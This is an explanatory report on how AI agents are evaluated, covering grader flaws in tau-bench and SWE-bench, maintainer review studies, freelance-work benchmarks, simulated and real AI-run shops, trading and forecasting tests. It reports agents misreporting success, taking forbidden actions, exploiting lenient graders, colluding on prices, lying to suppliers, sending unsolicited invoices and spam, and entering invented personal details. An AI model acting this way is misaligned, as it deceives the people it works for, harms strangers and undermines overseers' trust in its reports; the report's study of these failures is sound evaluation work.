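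| Shop tasks | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success by tau-bench's grader | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Clean success | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Success in all 4 runs | 58% | 31% | 46% |
| Clean success in all 4 runs | 24% | 4% | 3% |

Mistral's model ranks above Kimi on the ordinary score but below it on clean successes. The Mistral model typically erred by misstating prices, flight details and policy, whereas GPT-5 more often took actions that the rules did not allow.

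A GPT-5 judge decided whether each run met the conditions. Cao and colleagues then examined all 131 airline runs that had passed tau-bench's grader but failed the judge, and confirmed 94–95% of them as real violations. The judge therefore rarely raised false alarms, but this check doesn't show how many violations it missed, and a GPT-5 judge might miss more of them in GPT-5's own work. The method also treats all violations alike. An agent that misstates a ticket's refund terms fails just like one that skips a required authorisation, so a company would want to set its own conditions according to how serious each breach is. Rules that a program can test, such as a ban on refunds above a certain amount, don't need a judge.

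### Live websites and open-ended results

Evaluators can't reset a live website or read its database. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a grader that relies on screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's account. The grader scores conduct and outcome separately. If a shop's website is down and the agent reports this clearly, it can earn full marks for conduct, but the outcome is still a failure because the user received nothing.

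The information an agent sees during a task can also be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites that were interfered with during use. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and declared the job finished without opening the order to check its status. Four of the six agents that worked from page text declared completion in 99–100% of the runs with interference, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Real websites seldom show false information so systematically, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. The remedy is to reopen the order after submitting the return, which takes very little effort.

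Operating the page is no longer the main obstacle for agents on cooperative websites. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best agents, working only from screenshots, scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading values on the screen, and their reports usually didn't mention these errors.

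Many everyday requests have no single correct final state. There may be dozens of suitable flats to rent, and a different set next week. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 such tasks and sets criteria in advance instead of a fixed answer, averaging 7.6 criteria per task. For a request to find a rental studio, a program recomputes the monthly cost and compares it with the user's limit. A language model opens the listing the agent cited and checks that it supports the quoted rent and availability date. Another judging step then scores each part of the result from 1 to 5 against written descriptions, taking these findings into account. The agent passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

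The two best agents passed 54.55% of the tasks, and only 32.3% of all 1,771 runs passed. Even the stronger agents lost points mainly on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported. Two people independently scored a sample of the results, and Huang and colleagues compared the scores using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge agreed with the people about as well (0.63) as they agreed with each other (0.64). This is reassuring about the judge, but it also means that a borderline pass depends partly on who scores it.

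Huang and colleagues also regraded the same submissions after 30 days. The average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because prices and availability had changed. Agents therefore have to be compared on the same day. The decline also matters to users, who may not act on a recommendation immediately.

### How graders fail, and how to test them

A grader that rejects correct work mostly lowers the scores of strong agents, while one that accepts failures mostly raises the scores of weak agents. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct runs and accepts 5% of failed ones. An agent that really succeeds 90% of the time will score 81.5%, one that succeeds 50% of the time will score 47.5%, and one that never succeeds will score 5%.

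Yano and colleagues found both errors when they translated tau-bench. About 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. Some were impossible, and in others success depended on luck, for example because the customer's instructions didn't specify which payment card to use. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.1% of the valid airline tasks in English but only 27.8% of the six invalid ones.

The other error was in the scoring program. It treated an empty reply as a technical fault, retried it up to three times and then left the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, the model scored 28.7%. EverydayBench discards and repeats runs that end in a timeout or an execution failure, which could inflate the score of an agent that caused the interruption itself.

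An agent can even pass by doing nothing. If the correct response to a request is to refuse it, the database should stay unchanged, and an idle agent leaves it unchanged. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a 2025 guide to auditing such tests, pointed out that the original tau-bench counted empty responses as successes for this reason. Cao and colleagues found that an agent could also pass by accident when the simulated customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out. Graders that run software tests, like the one in the coding benchmark SWE-bench, also have flaws.

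Before testing any agents, evaluators can find many of these errors by giving the grader submissions whose correct verdicts they already know. For the customer on the wrong tariff, a basic set might be the following:

| Submission | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the grader disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| No reply and no change | Fail | Empty runs drop out of the score, or the goal was met at the start |
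| A message claiming a refund, but no refund | Fail | The grader relies on the agent's message |
| The right refund and tariff, plus a change to another account | Fail | Nothing checks for unwanted changes |
| A complete solution written by the evaluators | Pass | The task is impossible or the goal is wrong |
| The same result by another route, in other words | Pass | The grader demands one particular sequence or phrase |

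For tasks that call for a refusal, the grader should also require the agent to tell the customer why, so that an agent that says nothing fails. Huang and colleagues similarly tested their criteria on good and bad trial results, and revised the criteria until valid alternatives passed and known mistakes lost points.

This set won't catch everything, because it can include only mistakes that someone has thought of. Evaluators should also read a sample of real runs, including successful ones. Checking only the tasks that agents keep failing, as tau-bench did, finds impossible tasks but not tasks that are too easy to pass. Another warning sign that is easy to check is a weak model scoring as well as a strong one. Sound graders matter even more in training, where a model can learn to exploit their mistakes.

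### What a correct record can't show

AndroidWorld, a benchmark that *Work Agents* uses as an example, counts a messaging task as complete only when the intended message is in the phone's SMS database. The message's presence there is good evidence that the agent sent it, but doesn't show that anyone read it, or that a warning about a delay arrived in time for the recipient to change their plans.

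The billing agent's test has the same limit. It can't detect when a correct invoice confuses a customer, because the simulated customer never receives one. It also can't show whether a refund persuaded anyone to stay, because the simulation ends with the conversation.

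## Checking whether the recipient would accept the work

Software developers formally approve work every day, which customers of a support desk rarely do. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits with an explanation. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the program, reads it and either merges it into the code or asks for changes. Each merge is a recorded decision to accept the work, so evaluators can compare it with the result of an automated test.

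SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, relies on automated tests alone. Its 500 tasks come from problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The agent reads the problem report and edits the code as it stood before the original fix. The grader then runs one set of tests to check that the problem is gone and another to check that everything else still works. A team of 93 developers screened the tasks for vague descriptions and unsuitable tests.

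### METR's merge study

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 served as a check on the grader. METR placed each change in a private copy of the project as it had been at the time, and didn't reveal whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the change was to being ready to merge.

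Maintainers don't always agree, so a rejection may reflect the reviewer more than the code. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%, which means they accept its work half as often as human work that had already been merged.

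Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on roughly 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged its work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

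The standard error understates the uncertainty in the adjustment. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for such work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted one bad change in ten, a raw rate of 34% would correspond to 41% good changes, not 50%. Neither problem comes close to removing the gap.

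The gap persists under a more lenient standard, so fussiness over details doesn't explain it either. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being fit to merge. When METR repeated the analysis with that 80% mark as the standard for success, the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

Some changes were rejected for code quality, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others were rejected because they broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more work accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed the tests and failed at their basic purpose. With Claude 4 Opus, acceptance barely rose, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems.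 Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR leaves out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark when it came out. For scikit-learn alone, the difference is reversed.

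The study doesn't show that agents are incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a first review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial. Maintainers lacked the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, and they may have recognised the human-written changes from the project's history. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

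### Newer models and stricter graders

Evidence on 2026 models comes from benchmarks that try to grade work by a maintainer's standards. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, worded like the requests engineers receive. An AI agent follows experts' instructions to write tests suited to each submitted solution. According to Snorkel AI, a separate "taste judge" then scores whether the solution is economical, well made and consistent with the existing code.

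Claude Opus 5.5 produced working solutions to 61.8% of the tasks, but its solutions both worked and met the standard of taste on only 39.3% of them. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 60% and 36.8%. More than a third of each model's working solutions fell short on quality. The gaps of 22.5 and 23.2 points are close to METR's 24, but this is partly coincidence, because the tasks, the judge and the scoring all differ. The results do suggest that newer models still have the problem METR found.

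Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 maintainers to define what "mergeable" means in their own projects. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. The resulting criteria are weighted, and some are essential. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a submission scores zero if it fails any essential criterion and otherwise earns partial credit. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0. If that version keeps the same scoring, that figure is an average score, and the share of changes maintainers would merge could be quite different.

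### Tests that reject valid work

METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. Its check of the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 tasks, supports this, because the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. Tests in other benchmarks may reject valid work more often.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which had design faults and whose solutions had leaked into training data. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated the flagged tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents' review classed 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers' review classed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark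 is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

Some tests require details that are missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and so reject solutions that work. Others check too little and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI says many of these faults arose because developers wrote the tests to check one specific change, not to recognise every valid solution.

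The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least 10 points came from broken tasks. An agent could pass a broken task with an incomplete fix, a lucky guess at an unstated requirement, or a solution it had seen in training. The true share of broken tasks may be higher, because nobody closely inspected the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

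A human reviewer can recognise a good solution that the test's author never thought of. But human review is expensive, especially when the work is a building plan or an animated film.

### Freelance and professional work

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, covers 240 projects that freelancers on the platform Upwork had completed. One was a new design of an engagement ring, and another was a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median of 11.5 hours of human work and a price of $200 per project. Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the client's brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it.

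This standard combines two questions that a real client might answer differently: whether the work is as good as the professional's, and whether they would accept it. A client might gladly take slightly worse drawings for a quarter of the price, or refuse drawings that the evaluators consider equal to the professional's because they don't suit the client's taste.

When the index launched, the best agent met the standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about 6 points either way, so the half-point difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is too small to show which is better. Better models were only part of the reason for the early rise, because the spending limit per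 project also went up from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the newer agents worked with a second agent that criticised each draft.

The score rose from 17.9% to 41.3% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but that doesn't mean the work became twice as good. The score counts only deliverables that match the professional's, and many may previously have fallen just short. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on text-based tasks and found mostly broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of sudden leaps.

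Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an attempt to replace the human evaluators with an AI agent. The developers adjusted the agent until it accepted about as much of earlier models' work as people did, roughly 3%. They then applied it to two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8% and the human evaluators accepted 8.3%. The agent ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help a developer compare versions, but it can't show how much of the work a client would accept.

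One project shows why the judge was too generous. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, along with an attractive picture that was supposedly rendered from it but came from an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of work agents still do badly.

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare an AI's work with another professional's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. OpenAI also built an automated grader, but it agreed with the experts about 5 percentage points less often than they agreed with each other, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for expert grading.

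Many recent scores come from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in which language models judge the work. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and a 100-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 64% of comparisons. The rating doesn't show whether an employer would accept either model's work.

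In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 industry experts on over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields. The tasks include calculating legal fees from a billing register and laying out a circuit board. A program, rather than a judge, compares each result with a hidden reference. On the hardest tasks, agents fully succeed less than 1% of the time on average. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 public tasks, of which the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fully completes 45.9%. These scores aren't comparable with those on the first public set. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the first set, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and 43.4% on v1.1.

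A good-looking picture can't inflate the score from a fixed program. Such a program works well for grading legal fees, where the total is either right or wrong. It works less well for a video storyboard, because it can check that the expected shots are there, but a director might still reject the storyboard or prefer one with different shots.

None of these tests involves the person who would use the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, came closer by giving AI models tasks from their own organisation, Epoch, and judging the results by the standards they set for employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the test covered six models and 11 tasks. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment,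 GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard. But Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the first test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once a model can do them, models will keep failing it even while the organisation hands over more of its work.

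| Test | Who judges | Standard | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Three trained evaluators | At least as good as the paid professional's work | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Language models | Better than another model's work | 1861 Elo (Claude Opus 5, mid-2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | A program | Matches a hidden reference | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Epoch's own tasks | The organisation itself | What it expects of employees | No model meets it (November 2026) |

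Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval to correlate with real usefulness. They also point out that even a very high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do the whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and collected the necessary files.

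### Why acceptance is still a proxy

Reviewers miss some faults, so an agent can raise its acceptance rate by making its faults harder to see. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 30 of them with a serious hidden fault, and the reviewer accepts all the sound ones and catches 80% of the faulty ones. The reviewer accepts 76 changes, of which 6 are faulty. Suppose the agent's next version submits just as many faulty changes but writes tidier code and more confident explanations. Its faults are now harder to see, so the reviewer catches only half of them. Acceptance rises to 85%, and 15 of the accepted changes are faulty. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would have hidden faults in the same way from a client who didn't open the 3D model.

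Standards for accepting work also change. Maintainers had originally merged all 47 human changes in METR's study, but METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of the same code. These reviewers were different people, didn't have the original discussion, and may have had stricter expectations. METR expects the standards of open-source projects to change further as agents write and review more of the code. If maintainers become more lenient because they have too much to read, acceptance rates will rise even if the work doesn't improve.

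Rejected work can still be useful. A maintainer may need two minutes to fix a change that breaks a naming rule and two days to replace one that misunderstands the problem, yet both count as failures. Hong and colleagues found some work helpful even though they would have sent it back, but someone still had to find and correct each mistake. Recording how long it takes to make the work usable would distinguish minor failures from major ones.

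Accepted work may still go unused or fail to achieve its purpose. A client can approve a ring design and never have the ring made, and a maintainer can merge a feature that nobody turns on. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need long-term evaluation, such as improving a website's position in search results. A client could approve new page titles the day they arrive, but would have to watch the site's traffic for months to find out whether they had worked.

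## Tests in which agents run businesses, trade or forecast

Some tests need no grader because anyone can check the agent's result afterwards, such as the money in a bank account, the return on an investment, or the accuracy of a forecast once the event has happened. Such a score is hard to dispute, but it isn't always a real-world outcome. In a simulated shop, a program calculates how many drinks the customers buy, so the profit depends on the programmer's assumptions rather than on whether people choose to spend their own money, as it would in a real shop.

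### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, introduced Vending-Bench in 2025. In this simulation, each agent started with $500 and ran a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, counting unsold stock, while a person who played once finished with $844. But every model had runs in which the business failed. In one, the agent wrongly believed it had closed the business and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI.

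Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of Vending-Bench in which the agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

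Scores have risen quickly. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with just over $8,000, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). These balances exclude the cost of running the model, which was $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting these costs would cut Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

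### Real shops

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices, and people did the physical work. In about a month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Anthropic reports that employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

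For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer Claude models, gave the agent better tools for tracking costs, and added an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, and the shop began to make money, according to The Decoder. Anthropic gave more credit to new procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, than to the AI chief executive. Because it made these changes at around the same time, the before-and-after comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

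PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded an agent running a machine in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco that costs $7,500 a month, so the money would cover just over 13 months' rent. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two people, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a summary of a local reporter's visit in September, describes a shop that had no customers and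 was losing money fast.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026). After two weeks, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Six months later, the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). Curiosity probably brought in many of the early customers, so a two-week test would have been misleading.

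None of these shops had a human-run counterpart, so their results can't be attributed to the agents' management alone. A good manager might also have lost money in the same location, and office colleagues who enjoyed the experiment might have helped a bad one do well.

### Fifteen new businesses and a charity appeal

The latest test with real money, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, requires agents to come up with the business as well as run it. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece on November 30, 2026, and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had a bank account, card payments, web hosting and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

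| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $18, $254 | $95, $503 | $130, $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little on advertising. It also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Claude Fable 5.2's funeral programme business had the highest sales, $338, but also the largest loss. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model can build a business.

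GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into $15,515 over a simulated year in Vending-Bench, but its successor sold nothing to real people in 77 hours. The tasks also differ, because Vending-Bench provides a machine in a fixed place and customers who turn up every day, while a new business has to find its customers.

AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, gives agents goals that aren't always commercial. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat that anyone can watch. Their first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000 in roughly a month, most of it for Helen Keller International. The donations were real, but it's unclear how much difference the agents' work made. Some donors may have given because they were following the experiment, and some might otherwise have given the same money to another charity.

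### Why one profitable run proves little

In trading, the role of luck is easy to calculate. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 ran a live test, Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 for 17 days. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. The other four lost money, and GPT-5 lost more than 60%.

If six traders have no skill, an even chance of making a profit, and independent results, the chance that at least one makes a profit is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 98%, so a single winner among them is almost no evidence of skill. A particular agent's profit is also weak evidence. Suppose an exceptionally good trader's average yearly profit equals the standard deviation of its yearly profits. Over 17 days, its average profit is 17/365, or 4.7%, of the yearly average, but the standard deviation is √(17/365), or 21.6%, of the yearly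 standard deviation. If profits are normally distributed, this trader makes a profit about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for one with no skill. If one agent in ten were this good and the rest had no skill, seeing an agent make a profit would raise the chance that it was one of the good ones from 10% to 11.5%.

Testing for longer helps, but slowly. This excellent trader would need four years for its average total profit to be two standard deviations above zero. Running more copies of the agent over the same two weeks helps less than it seems to, because they all face the same market. Evaluators should repeat the test in different periods and compare the agent with a simple rule, such as buying and holding the same assets. If those assets rise by 20%, an agent that gains 15% has done worse than the rule.

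Simulations are easier to repeat, but a single run can still mislead. On Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 ± $1,338, over five runs each. If the ± figures are standard deviations of individual runs, GPT-5.6 Sol would finish ahead in about 26% of single-run comparisons. If they are standard errors of the averages, it would finish ahead in about 39%.

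Five real businesses per model are also too few to rank the models. GPT-6.2 Astra lost $113 less per business than Claude Fable 5.2, but the standard error of that difference is about $88, so the order could easily be due to chance. A better test would have each model run more businesses, give human founders the same budget, and last long enough for the first customers to come back.

### Forecasts and the Brier score

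Forecasting avoids some of these difficulties. A model and people can answer the same hundreds of questions. The forecast usually doesn't influence the event, so evaluators don't have to work out what would have happened without it.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the result o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

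Brier score = average of (p − o)².

Lower is better. Suppose an agent makes three forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates this month? | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Will the strike end by Friday? | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Will the bill pass this year? | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The agent's score is 0.54/3, or 0.18. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Most of the agent's score comes from its one confident mistake, but that doesn't prove the forecast was bad, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time.

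An agent gets the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by forecasting the probability it believes. If it believes an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while forecasting 100% gives 0.30. If only first place counts, honest forecasting is no longer always the best strategy, because exaggerating worsens a forecaster's average score but may improve its chance of an exceptional one.

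ForecastBench, a live benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't have leaked into a model's training data. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Both scores are adjusted for question difficulty, because anyone can score well on easy questions. Based on the trend at the time, the institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Results for the newest models are always delayed because the events have to happen first.

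A good Brier score shows that a forecaster is accurate, but a forecast is useful only if it improves someone's decision. A question about a football match counts as much towards the score as one about a flood. Developers can also train models on these scores, since each forecast can be scored automatically once its question resolves.

### What agents did to make money

A profit score counts money the same way however the agent made it. This matters in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending machines at the same location. In one game, where all the agents paid $1.50 for a drink, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

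Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it wrote at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed price floors. It also broke 11 truces and refunded customers only $8.54 across the six games.

Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run it was paying $1.35 per can of soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a new supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. The lie saved 35 cents a can, and the savings counted towards its score like any others.

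Andon Labs found such lies by reading the agents' emails, notes and reasoning. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol lied and GPT-6 Astra never did, though their balances differ by only 7%.

Astra's result also shows that an agent can come first without lying, though honesty may still reduce some models' earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. According to Novak's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (2026), Anthropic had dropped some business training that Andon Labs believes had encouraged dishonesty. That training also covered business skills, so honesty isn't necessarily why the model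 earned less.

Nobody loses real money in these simulations, and an agent might behave differently if it recognises that it is in one. But agents have also treated real people badly. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." In 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. After email providers limited its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers and sent them so much advertising that one publicly complained of getting about three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

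Muse, another of the seven, was idle for more than 40 hours straight and earned nothing. The two agents that bothered hundreds of people also earned nothing, so revenue alone doesn't distinguish them from Muse. If one stranger had paid a $599 invoice, Qwen would have had the highest revenue of the seven.

Agents can also cause problems when they haven't been told to make money. In December 2025, AI Village agents whose goal was to perform random acts of kindness sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited thank-you email, which infuriated him.

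Rules can prevent harms that organisers foresee, as the ban on unsolicited sales messages in Make Me a Million-Bench was meant to do. But Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date. These choices affected the ranking only through profit. Evaluators who care about such conduct need guardrail measures alongside the balance, such as the share of justified refund requests paid, the number of false statements in a sample of the agent's messages, and complaints from people who never agreed to deal with the agent.

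## Randomised trials of agents and assistants at work

A randomised trial supplies the comparison that the agent-run shops lacked. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in the Philippines in which one group of job applicants could choose between a human interviewer and an AI voice agent. The 78% who chose the agent scored lower on language and analytical tests than those who chose a person, so comparing these two sets of volunteers would have made the agent look worse than it was. For the main comparison, a computer therefore assigned other applicants at random to a human interviewer or the agent.

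An analyst could have corrected for test scores, because the firm records them. Random assignment also balances, on average, traits that nobody records, such as how much an applicant wants the job. Any single trial will still have some imbalance by chance, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, accounts for this.

Evaluators then have to compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose the company in the billing example randomly assigns 5,000 customers to its agent and 5,000 to staff, and the agent passes its 750 hardest cases to staff. Evaluators still count those 750 customers in the agent's group. If they left them out, they would be comparing the agent's easier cases with both the easy and hard cases assigned to staff.

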